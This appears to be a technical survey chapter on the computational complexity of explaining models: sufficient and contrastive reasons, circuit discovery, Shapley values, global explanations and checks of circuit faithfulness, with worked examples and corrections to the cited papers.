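The toy network with three inputs outputs 1 when x₂ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₃ is 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are both sufficient reasons. The smallest contrastive reason is {x₂}. The set {x₁, x₃} is also contrastive, because setting both features to 0 flips the output, but setting only one does not.

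Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. If the two didn't overlap, one could flip the decision by changing the contrastive features while the sufficient ones stayed fixed. Similarly, every circuit overlaps every blocking set when the test of faithfulness is monotonic, as it always is for sufficient reasons.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, linear classifiers and MLPs on four queries. One query, counting completions, means fixing some features and counting the settings of the others that give the output 1. Bassan and colleagues studied the same queries for ensembles, in which several models vote, and added Shapley values, which divide credit among features. In the table, P means a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

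| Query | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Ensemble of trees or of linear classifiers | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
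| Shapley value | P | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

In a decision tree, an algorithm finds the smallest contrastive reason by working up from the leaves. It gives each leaf a value of 0 if the leaf has the opposite decision and infinity if it has the same decision. Each branching point gets the smaller of two values, which are the value of the branch the input follows and one more than the value of the other branch. The value at the root is the number of features that must change. No path tests the same feature twice, so the algorithm never counts a change twice.

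A linear classifier allows an even simpler method. Suppose the output is

step(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 6x₄ − 6)

and every feature is 1, which gives a score of 6. If we leave a feature free, the score can fall by at most that feature's weight. A set of features can therefore be free exactly when their weights add up to at most 6. To free as many as possible, we start with the smallest weights. Features x₁, x₂ and x₃ use up the 6 points, so {x₄} is the smallest sufficient reason. Someone who freed x₄ first would end up with {x₁, x₂, x₃}, which is subset-minimal but three times as large. For the smallest contrastive reason we start with the largest weights instead. Changing x₄ and x₃ lowers the score to −3.

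Decision trees have no single ranking of features, because how useful a feature is depends on which others are fixed. This is why finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a single tree.

Finding the smallest contrastive reason for a network's decision is hard because it can require finding a graph's smallest vertex cover, the smallest set of vertices that includes an endpoint of every edge. A network can take one input per vertex and test whether the vertices set to 1 form a cover. If all inputs start at 0, the smallest change that turns the output on gives the smallest vertex cover. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because a proposed reason must guarantee the same output for every setting of the remaining features. The proof uses a logic problem in which, given an OR of several ANDs, one must find the shortest part of a particular AND that still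 guarantees the whole formula is true.

In every row, ensembles are about as hard to explain as networks. An ensemble of networks is no harder to explain than one network, because one can combine its members into a single network in polynomial time. Ensembles with a fixed number of trees are an exception, since an algorithm can list all their subset-minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time. A smallest sufficient reason is then a smallest set that shares at least one feature with each of them, and one can use a SAT solver to find it.

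### Ranking model classes by complexity

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given query if the query belongs to a lower complexity class for the first. By this standard, trees are more interpretable than networks on all four of the original queries. Linear classifiers are more interpretable than networks on three and tie with them on counting. However, an efficient algorithm can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage for linear classifiers, but not for networks under standard assumptions. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are more interpretable overall, because finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear classifiers and counting is easier for trees.

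Shallow and deep networks have the same complexity in the table because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. To separate them, the paper uses a variant of the W hierarchy built from majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. If the levels of that hierarchy are all different, finding the smallest contrastive reason is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result requires weights with few digits.

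These rankings agree with what most practitioners already believed, which is some evidence for the definition. But they are based on running time relative to the size of the model, and different kinds of model can need very different sizes to compute the same function. A linear classifier can take a majority vote of 101 features with 101 equal weights. A decision tree for the same vote must test at least 51 features on every path, so it has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, about two quadrillion. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of that tree is useless. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability, and they note that it depends on the choice of queries and does not account for the human reader.

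### One hidden layer is enough

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. The proof is a variant of the clique network used for circuits. Each vertex of the graph becomes an input feature, and each edge gets a hidden neuron that is active only when both endpoints are 1. The output turns on when at least k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active. The input to explain has every feature set to 1. (As before, a graph with fewer edges than this needs no network.)

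If k vertices form a clique, fixing their features at 1 keeps all the edge neurons between them active, so the output stays on and the k features are a sufficient reason. Conversely, if some k features are a sufficient reason, the output stays on even when all other features are 0. Only the edge neurons between the k fixed vertices can then be active. There are k(k−1)/2 of these only if every pair is joined, so the vertices form a clique.

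In the earlier graph with edges AB, BC, CA, CD and DE, and with k = 3, fixing A, B and C is enough, but fixing B, C and D is not, because setting A and E to 0 leaves only two active edges, BC and CD.

Changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes this network's output from 1 to 0. One can therefore check a proposed reason by running the network once with all the free features set to 0. The only difficulty is choosing which features to include in the reason, so the proof establishes NP-hardness rather than the Σ₂ᵖ-hardness that holds for general networks.

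A second network shows that approximate answers are hard too. It uses the dominating set problem, in which everyone must be chosen or have a friend who is. Each person is an input feature and has an AND neuron that is active only if that person and all their friends are 1. The output is 1 when no AND neuron is active, and the input to explain sets every feature to 0. A sufficient reason must keep every AND neuron inactive whatever values the free features take. For each person, it must therefore fix that person or one of their friends at 0, so the people it fixes form a dominating set.

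With friendships given by the same graph, {C, D} is a smallest sufficient reason. The number of features always equals the number of people chosen, so, as with ablation, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest reason within any constant factor unless P = NP. The original construction puts a layer of NOT neurons before the output, but weights of −1 from the AND neurons to the output have the same effect, so one hidden layer is enough here too.

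### Reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason must preserve the decision under every setting of the other features, however unlikely, so it may have to include most of the input. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision with probability at least δ when the other features are drawn at random. In the toy network on (1, 1, 1), fixing x₂ alone preserves the output in three of the four settings of x₁ and x₃, so {x₂} is a probabilistic sufficient reason for δ = 0.75.

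The relaxation makes the explanations smaller but the search harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) credits Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the complexity of this search. Wäldchen and colleagues proved the problem NPᴾᴾ-hard for classifiers written as an AND of ORs, and the hardness extends to networks and tree ensembles. NPᴾᴾ is NP with an added device that instantly determines whether most assignments satisfy a formula. It contains Σ₂ᵖ, and theorists believe it is larger. The extra difficulty comes from having to count completions to confirm a probability.

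Settling for a subset-minimal reason no longer helps much either. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding one is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, where greedy deletion easily finds an ordinary subset-minimal reason. Greedy deletion fails because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Take a model with three features that outputs 0 exactly when two of them are 1, and explain its output of 1 on the input (1, 1, 1):

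| Features fixed at 1 | Remaining cases with output 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| any one | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| any two | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 100% |

For δ = 0.6, fixing no features is enough. But an algorithm that starts with all three features and deletes them one at a time stops immediately, because deleting any one of them lowers the probability to 50 percent.

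Bassan and colleagues describe all these problems, including contrastive ones, as a search for the smallest set S whose value v(S) reaches a threshold δ. For sufficient reasons, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same, and for contrastive ones it is the probability that the decision changes. Ordinary sufficient reasons have δ = 1. The running time depends on whether v is monotonic. For a single input with δ below 1, v need not be monotonic, and no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest explanation within any bounded factor, even in very simple settings. Averaging v over all inputs makes it monotonic, which allows efficient algorithms for some global explanations.

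### Additive models

The ranking method for linear classifiers needs less than linearity. It works whenever the score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. Neural additive models have this form:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a small neural network that takes a single feature as input. Changing feature i can reduce the score by at most fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the minimum of fᵢ over the values the feature may take. As before, a set of features can be free exactly when the maximum reductions for those features add up to no more than the score, so it is best to free the features with the smallest maximum reductions.

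The new difficulty is finding each minimum. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs, though each call can itself take exponential time. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. For each feature separately, repeatedly halve the interval that contains the minimum of fᵢ. Stop once the intervals are narrow enough to put the losses in order.
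2. Search the ordered list by halving, and use the verifier on the whole model to find how many of the most important features have to stay fixed.

The second stage takes about log₂ n calls for n features. The first stage takes more calls when two losses are almost equal, but the total is at most linear in the number of bits needed to write down the model. For general networks, the standard method needs exponentially many calls in the number of features.

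The experiments allowed each feature to vary only within a small range around its actual value. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest explanations had 4 features on average and took 36 seconds to find, while greedy deletion took over ten minutes and returned more than 16 features. On a credit dataset, a greedy search that used a good ordering averaged 3.82 features, very close to the minimum of 3.76. When 1,000 evenly spaced samples per query replaced the verifier, only 31 percent of the explanations on that dataset were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the component functions.

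In a monotonic network, such as the clique network above, checking a reason is easy but choosing the features is hard. Bassan and colleagues contrast this with additive models, where checking is hard but the features are easy to choose once the losses are known.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of explaining an additive model's decision depends on its features and components. If each feature has only a few possible values, an algorithm can find the smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons in polynomial time by trying them all. Polynomial time is also enough when the components are made from cubic curves, because their minima can be calculated directly. With neural components and real-valued features, even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, which fits Bournez and colleagues' result that a network with a single input can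 be hard to analyze. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still easier than in a general network, because it takes only a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver. Sorting real-valued features such as age into a few bands, as many users of additive models already do, makes these problems solvable in polynomial time.

### What interactions change

Additive models cannot represent interactions between features, such as when a drug is dangerous only in combination with another. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models whose components can each depend on several features. A model's order is the largest number of features in any of its components.

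Once components share features, the losses no longer add up. In one of their examples, one component depends on x₁ and x₂ and another on x₂ and x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1, the components behave as follows:

| x₂ | First component | Second component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₂ can safely be free. Adding the worst case of each component would give −4, but that would require x₂ to be 0 and 1 at once. The effect of freeing a feature also depends on which others are free, so no single feature ranking is right for every set.

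According to a theorem of Refaeli and colleagues, this is enough to make the smallest sufficient reason Σ₂ᵖ-hard again for models of some constant order. Their printed proof starts from a logic problem that its own conditions limit to a constant number of variables, which would make the problem easy. The theorem is still correct, and the following argument, which is not in the paper, proves it for order three.

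A standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem asks whether there is a choice of bits y such that, for every choice of bits z, at least one condition on a list holds. Each condition is an AND of at most three parts, such as "y₁ and not y₂ and z₁". We build a model with one feature for each bit of z and two features for each bit of y, a "yes" feature and a "no" feature. In the input to explain, all the yes and no features are 1, and z has values for which some condition holds. The score has three ingredients:

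- a constant of −1/2;
- plus 1 for each condition that holds, where "y₁" means that the yes feature of y₁ is 1 and "not y₁" means that its no feature is 1;
- a penalty, larger than the number of conditions, for each bit of y whose yes and no features are both 0.

Now we ask for a sufficient reason with no more features than y has bits. It must fix the yes or the no feature of every bit, since otherwise both could become 0 and the penalty would flip the output. The size limit then leaves room for exactly one feature per bit, so picking a reason amounts to picking y. In the worst case, all the unfixed yes and no features are 0 and z is arbitrary. The output therefore stays the same exactly when, for every z, the chosen y satisfies at least one condition.

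Interactions of order two are also enough to make the problem this hard. One can add a feature that stands for the product of two others and raise the score whenever its value is wrong, so that its value is always right in the worst case. Each condition then splits into terms with two features. The pairwise models in common use are therefore as hard to explain, in the worst case, as unrestricted networks.

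Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to require a stricter kind of explanation, a "strongly sufficient" reason, which must preserve the decision even if a shared feature could take a different value in each component, as in the impossible case that gave −4. Losses then add up across components, and an optimization solver can find the smallest such reason. It is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may include features that an ordinary reason could leave out. In tests with pairwise models, these reasons were smaller on average than those from both greedy methods on only four of the nine datasets.

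The second way is to limit the interactions. Components that share features, directly or through a chain of others, are put in the same group. If each group has at most s features, it can be treated as one large component. For constant s, a linear number of solver rounds then finds a smallest ordinary sufficient reason. On a German credit dataset, these reasons contained 31 percent of the features on average, compared with 55 and 66 percent for the greedy methods. The groups must stay small because the method considers every subset of a group's features. On a bike-sharing dataset, it solved every case for models of order two and three but had much more trouble at order four, where the largest groups had six features.

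### Shapley values

Shapley values give each feature a share of the credit for a decision, whereas sufficient and contrastive reasons either include a feature or leave it out. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the input's features one at a time. The expected output is computed with the unrevealed features drawn at random.

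For the toy network on (1, 1, 1), with each unrevealed feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output starts at 3/8. Revealing x₁ raises it to 1/2, then revealing x₂ raises it to 1, and revealing x₃ leaves it at 1. Averaging the change from each feature over all six orders gives x₂ a value of 11/24 and the other two features 2/24 each. The three values add up to 5/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the initial expected output of 3/8.

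Shapley values can be easy to compute even though their definition involves exponentially many sets of features. If a model outputs a sum of functions fᵢ(xᵢ), one for each feature, and the features are independent, the contributions of all other features cancel, so the Shapley value of feature i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ. Bassan and colleagues show that computing this difference takes polynomial time when the features have few possible values or the functions fᵢ are cubic curves.

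Turning the same score into a yes/no decision makes the problem #P-complete. A feature's effect now depends on how often the other features bring the total close enough to the threshold for it to change the decision, and computing this amounts to counting completions. For linear classifiers, the difficulty comes from weights with many digits. With 50 yes/no features and whole-number weights from 0 to 100, the total has at most 5,001 possible values, and an algorithm can count how many settings produce each value by adding one feature at a time. For ensembles of linear classifiers, Bassan and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values is #P-hard even when the weights are small. For tree ensembles, they found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed.

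Explaining an additive classifier's score avoids the hard problem of computing Shapley values for its decision. The two explanations can differ, because when a score is far above the threshold, a feature may account for a large share of it without being able to change the decision.

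## Explanations for one input and for all inputs

The local version of the sufficient circuit query is to decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons agrees with the network on a given input x. In the global version, a single circuit of that size must agree with the network on every x. This raises the problem from NP to Σ₂ᵖ, but only when there are too many inputs to list. Checking a proposed circuit on a thousand inputs is still fast, but n input bits give 2ⁿ inputs.

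To show that the global question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, Adolfi and colleagues needed networks in which the requirements on the circuit vary with the input, so they could not use networks whose output does not depend on the input.

### Shortening a formula that is always true

The proof starts from a problem about formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of variables or negated variables. In this problem, each term contains at most three of them. Given such a formula that is always true, the problem is to decide whether some k of its terms are enough to keep it always true. This is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Checking a choice of k terms still requires showing that no assignment makes all of them false.

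An example with four terms is "(x and y) or (x and not y) or (not x) or (not y)":

| x, y | x and y | x and not y | not x | not y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 1, 0 | false | true | false | true |
| 0, 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 0, 0 | false | false | true | true |

Only "x and y" covers the first row, and only "not x" covers the third. The second row needs one of the other two terms, so the minimum is three terms.

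For a formula with n variables, the network has five layers:

- an input neuron for each variable;
- two neurons for each variable, one that copies it and one that negates it;
- an AND neuron for each term, and one "gadget" neuron that adds up all 2n neurons of the second layer and subtracts n − 1;
- a second AND neuron for each term, active only if the term's first neuron and the gadget neuron are both active;
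- an output neuron, which gives 1 if any neuron in the fourth layer is active.

(The paper omits the minus sign from the gadget neuron's bias.) The whole network outputs 1 on every input because the formula is always true.

The gadget neuron forces a circuit to keep the entire second layer. On every input, exactly one of each variable's two neurons is active, so the gadget neuron has activation n − (n − 1) = 1. If a circuit leaves out any second-layer neuron, some input lowers the sum to n − 1, and the gadget neuron and the output both have activation 0. A globally sufficient circuit must therefore contain the n input neurons, the 2n second-layer neurons, the gadget neuron and the output neuron. It can only choose which terms to keep, and each term adds two neurons. A global circuit of 3n + 2 + 2k neurons therefore exists exactly when k terms are enough. Without the gadget neuron, a circuit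 could save neurons by choosing terms that use few variables, so its size would no longer determine the number of terms.

The example network has 16 neurons, and its smallest global circuits have 14. On the input (1, 1), eight neurons are enough: the two inputs, the copies of x and y, the gadget neuron, the two neurons for "x and y", and the output. The local question is easy in all networks of this kind because any term that is true on the given input is enough, so all the difficulty of the global question comes from having to cover every input with the same few terms.

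### What a SAT solver can do

A local query translates into a single SAT formula of manageable size. If the circuit has to work on a list of inputs, the formula contains one copy of the network's constraints for each input. Covering all inputs of a network with 20 input bits this way would take over a million copies. An efficient translation of every global query into SAT would put a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem in NP, which theorists do not expect.

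A solver can still help if we use it repeatedly. One call finds a small circuit that agrees with the network on a short list of inputs. A second call looks for an input on which the two differ. If it finds one, we add that input to the list and repeat both calls. In the example, a list containing only (1, 1) gives the eight-neuron circuit, and the second call could then return (0, 1), where that circuit outputs 0. The procedure always ends with a correct answer, but the list may not stay short.

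### Why global reasons can be unique

Finding an explanation made of input features can be easier when it must hold for all inputs instead of one. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input, meaning that any two inputs that agree on these features get the same output. They proved that every model has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason.

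The smallest global reason consists of the features that can each flip the output on their own for at least one input. Every global reason must contain these features. They are also enough, because if two inputs agree on them, we can turn one input into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time, and no step changes the output.

There can be far more local reasons. Suppose a model has 20 features and outputs 1 when at least ten of them are 1. If all 20 are 1, any ten features form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons.

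The paper also describes a duality between local and global reasons. Sufficient and contrastive reasons for the same input always overlap, so a global sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason of every input. This makes it a hitting set for the contrastive reasons. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, but the contrastive reasons have a special structure. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a decision, changing them one after the other must flip it at one of the two steps, so one of the two features is a contrastive reason by itself for some input. The smallest hitting set consists of all such single features.

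The paper's illustration is inconsistent with this. It lists {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} as all the contrastive reasons of a model and gives {2, 4} as the smallest hitting set. But {1, 4} and {2, 5} are just as small, which would contradict uniqueness, so no model can have exactly these contrastive reasons.

Global contrastive reasons, which must be able to flip the decision on every input, are not unique. For x₁ ⊕ x₂, changing either feature always flips the output, so {x₁} and {x₂} both qualify. Global circuits are not unique either. The DNF network has two smallest ones, because either "x and not y" or "not y" can cover the input (1, 0).

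### Where the global question is easier or harder

The table below gives the results for five questions, with the local result first and the global result second in each cell. A feature is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, which happens exactly when changing that feature alone flips the decision. A feature is redundant if no subset-minimal sufficient reason contains it. The global versions of necessity and redundancy require the condition to hold for every input, and global counting adds up the matching completions over all inputs.

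| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P; P | P; coNP-complete | coNP-complete; coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete; P | P; coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete; coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P; P | #P-complete; #P-complete | #P-complete; #P-complete |
| Is a feature redundant? | coNP-complete; P | coNP-complete; coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete; coNP-complete |
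| Is a feature necessary? | P; P | P; P | P; coNP-complete |

In a decision tree, a set of features fails to be a global reason if two leaves with opposite decisions have paths that agree on those features. A tree with 100 leaves has only 4,950 pairs of leaves to compare. An algorithm can start with all the features and drop each one that is not needed. Because the minimal global reason is unique, the algorithm finds the smallest one regardless of the order in which it tries the features.

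The same uniqueness lowers the problem's complexity for networks from Σ₂ᵖ to coNP. A proof that no global reason has k or fewer features only needs to list k + 1 features such that changing any one of them flips the output on some input. Calling a network verifier once per feature is enough to find the smallest global reason.

For networks, the order is reversed for necessity, which is easier to check for one input than for all inputs. For one input, we change the feature and run the network again to see whether the output changes. For all inputs, consider a network that computes "F and g", where F is a logical formula and g is an additional feature. Changing g flips the output exactly when F is true, so checking whether g is necessary for every input requires checking whether F is always true.

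### A linear model

Linear classifiers have easy local reasons and hard global ones. Consider

output = step(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + ½x₄ − 12¼)

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the score is 5¼. We can free x₄ and x₁, which lowers it by at most 3½, but freeing x₂ as well could lower it by 8½. The smallest local reason is therefore {x₂, x₃}.

The global reason contains all four features, because each one matters on some input. The feature x₄ matters only when the other three add up to exactly 12, since it then determines whether the total reaches 12¼. This happens when x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0, because 3 + 9 = 12.

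If we replace 12¼ with 11¼, x₄ matters only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 11. None do, so the global reason shrinks to {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Deciding whether the last feature can be dropped is therefore the subset sum problem with the "yes" and "no" answers exchanged, which is coNP-complete.

As with counting completions, this difficulty depends on weights with many digits. It also depends on the features being discrete. If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, the first three can reach every total from 0 to 17, including 11. Whether x₄ matters then depends only on the smallest and largest possible totals, which are easy to compute. An appendix to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* therefore appears to be wrong in stating that the hardness carries over to continuous features.

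### Averaging over inputs

A global sufficient reason has to include every feature that matters for at least one input, which may be nearly all the features. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues relax the definition by averaging over inputs. They draw a random input, keep its values for the features in S, and redraw the rest. The output must then stay the same with probability at least δ on average.

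The toy network outputs 1 on three of its eight inputs, so two random inputs get the same output with probability (3/8)² + (5/8)², or 53 percent. Fixing x₂ raises this to 81 percent, the average over its two values. When x₂ is 0, the output is always 0, and when x₂ is 1, two random inputs get the same output with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 percent. The set {x₂} is therefore a global reason for δ = 0.8, while the strict definition requires all three features.

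Fixing another feature divides the inputs into smaller groups, which never lowers the average agreement within groups. Greedy deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal reason. If a dataset replaces the full range of inputs, the algorithm only has to run the model on each example and count agreements, which takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run. The corresponding local problem remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles on the same kind of dataset, because fixing a feature can lower the probability of agreement for an individual input.

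Under the relaxation, subset-minimal global reasons are no longer guaranteed to be unique, and for δ below 1 some models have exponentially many. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm can still approximate the smallest global contrastive reason within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the dataset's size.

### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

Sufficient reasons normally have to hold for every combination of the free features, including combinations that never occur. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a decision tree that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Some pixels might determine the decision for real digits but not when the rest of the image shows part of a cat. To exclude such cases, they add a detector, a second model that accepts only realistic inputs. A sufficient reason then has to preserve the decision only on inputs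 that the detector accepts, and a contrastive reason has to be a set of features that can be changed to produce an accepted input with a different decision.

They proved that such explanations are at least as hard to find as explanations of the detector itself. A variant of their argument shows why. Suppose we want to explain a network g's decision on an input x. We can use a very simple classifier that outputs 1 only on x, and a detector that accepts x and every input on which g decides differently than it does on x. Changing x to any other accepted input flips the simple classifier's decision, so its realistic contrastive reasons are exactly the ordinary contrastive reasons of g.

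With a neural network as the detector, the complexity of explaining simple models changes as follows:

| Question about one input | Tree, all inputs allowed | Linear classifier, all inputs allowed | Either one, with a network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

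If the classifier and detector are both trees or both networks, they can be combined into a single model of the same type, so finding explanations is no harder than without the detector. This is not possible for linear classifiers unless P = NP. Suppose a linear classifier outputs 1 when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ is at least 12, and a linear detector accepts an input as realistic when the same sum is at most 12. Starting from all zeros, a realistic change flips the decision only if it makes the sum exactly 12, so finding a contrastive reason means solving subset sum.

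When inputs are restricted to realistic ones, there can also be more than one minimal global reason, because the proof of uniqueness changes one feature at a time and may pass through unrealistic inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in practice, a model that outputs x₁ has two minimal global reasons, {x₁} and {x₂}. Finding the smallest global reason can then be NP-hard even if the realistic inputs form a short list. For example, the list might contain the all-zero input with output 0 and, for each committee, an input with output 1 in which only the features of its members are 1. A global reason has to distinguish the all-zero input from all the others, so it must include a member of every committee.

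### Interpretability illusions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching parentheses and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations with clustering and dimensionality reduction. The simplified models matched the originals well on inputs like the training data, but less well on inputs that required systematic generalization. In some cases only the original generalized, and in others the simplified model generalized better.

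Adolfi and colleagues argue that the complexity gap between local and global circuits partly explains such illusions. They add that common heuristics, which remove one component at a time, are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but cannot be expected to find globally faithful ones.

But an illusion can arise even when the problem is easy. In the DNF network, the eight-neuron circuit is an exact solution to the local query on (1, 1) and is easy to find. It still fails on (0, 1), because agreement on one input does not guarantee agreement on the others. A researcher who asked only the local query could get this circuit even if P were equal to NP.

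The gap might still explain why researchers settle for local questions. However, the tests that exposed the illusions also used finite sets of inputs. Requiring a circuit to match the network on those inputs too would only lengthen the list of inputs, and the query would stay in NP. The hardness becomes relevant when someone wants a guarantee for every input. Quasi-minimality doesn't explain the failures either. It allows superfluous components, but a circuit can contain them and still be faithful.

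Some apparent failures may be measurement noise, which could account for small gaps but not large, consistent ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, resampling the test examples could by itself change the estimate of a circuit's faithfulness by a median of 5.6 percentage points across dataset variants. The paper therefore counts a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant only if its shortfall exceeds such variation.

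The experimental set-up can also cause illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, discuss a different kind of illusion, in methods that patch only some directions within a layer's activations. They attribute the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated these methods, and argue that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

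A more direct explanation for circuits is that researchers may be optimizing the wrong score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that automated methods found for the same task. Circuits with better faithfulness scores sometimes performed worse on held-out examples. In one group of these misranked pairs, where removed components were set to zero, the circuit with the better score performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A faster search algorithm would not fix this, because it would only be better at finding circuits with high scores.

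## Checking whether a circuit or explanation is faithful

A researcher who has found a circuit, perhaps with a heuristic, still needs to check whether it is faithful. Checking this for a single input takes one run of the network and one of the circuit, but checking it for all possible inputs is coNP-complete.

### From satisfiability to faithfulness

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why the check is hard. Take the formula "(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or w)", and give each condition a neuron that is active when an assignment violates it:

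v₁ = relu(z − x − y)
v₂ = relu(x − y − w)
c = relu(1) = 1
output = step(c − v₁ − v₂ − 1)

The network outputs 1 exactly when the input satisfies both conditions. The circuit that omits c always outputs 0, so it is faithful only if no assignment satisfies the formula, as in the earlier argument about robustness to losing a single neuron. In this example the circuit is not faithful, because y = 1 satisfies both conditions. The same construction works for every 3-SAT formula and needs only one hidden layer, so a fast test of faithfulness would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

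### Reachability in ReLU networks

Many networks take real numbers as inputs, such as pixel brightness. The basic question about them, called reachability, is whether any allowed input produces an allowed output, given linear constraints on both. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

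To show that reachability is in NP, Katz and colleagues guess an input and check it, but they do not bound the number of digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU neurons are active, which picks out a region where the network is linear. Linear programming can then find a suitable input in that region, or show that none exists there, in polynomial time. With r ReLU neurons there are at most 2ʳ patterns to try, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of ReLU neurons.

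A hardness proof has to make real-valued inputs behave like bits. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork that was supposed to accept only values near 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange use relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½), which equals the distance between x and ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. They add up the distances for all n variables and subtract the output of a violation neuron for each condition, like v₁ and v₂ above. The total reaches n/2 only if every input is a bit and no condition fails. Reachability is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if every weight and bias is either 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, extends the hardness proof to networks that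 use only ReLU neurons.

Allowing the circuit some error does not make the check easy either. The following argument is not in either paper. Suppose each condition involves three different variables and no assignment satisfies them all. If we round every input to the nearest bit, some condition fails. Let t be the total distance that rounding moved the three inputs in that condition. Before rounding, those distances lowered the first part of the total by t, and the condition's violation was at least 1 − t, so the total never exceeds n/2 − 1. A final neuron, relu(total − n/2 + 1), therefore always outputs 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable, but reaches 1 on some input if it is satisfiable. A circuit without this neuron always outputs 0, so checking whether it stays within ½ of the network on every input is coNP-hard.

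### Pairing a network with its circuit

The verifiers that answer reachability questions normally take one network at a time. To use them on circuits, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier checks whether any input in a given region makes the network's and the circuit's scores for the correct class differ by more than a tolerance δ. The region contains every image that differs from one of the given images by at most ε in each pixel.

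A second encoding tests whether the circuit depends on the choice of patched values. The circuit runs on a fixed image, while the full network runs on any image in the region and supplies the activations of everything outside the circuit. If the verifier finds no violation, the circuit works for all patched values that images in the region can produce.

Their main algorithm greedily deletes components in a single pass from the last layer to the first. It calls the verifier once per component and drops the component if the verifier proves that the rest still passes.

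If the test is monotonic, one pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The algorithm keeps a component only if the current circuit fails without it, and by monotonicity the smaller final circuit also fails without it. The final circuit is therefore locally minimal, and under a monotonic test every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal.

According to Hadad and colleagues, the test should be monotonic if it requires the circuit to pass both kinds of check at once and the patching region includes the input region. This is because adding a component to the circuit replaces an arbitrary patched value with the component's own value, which the earlier check already covered.

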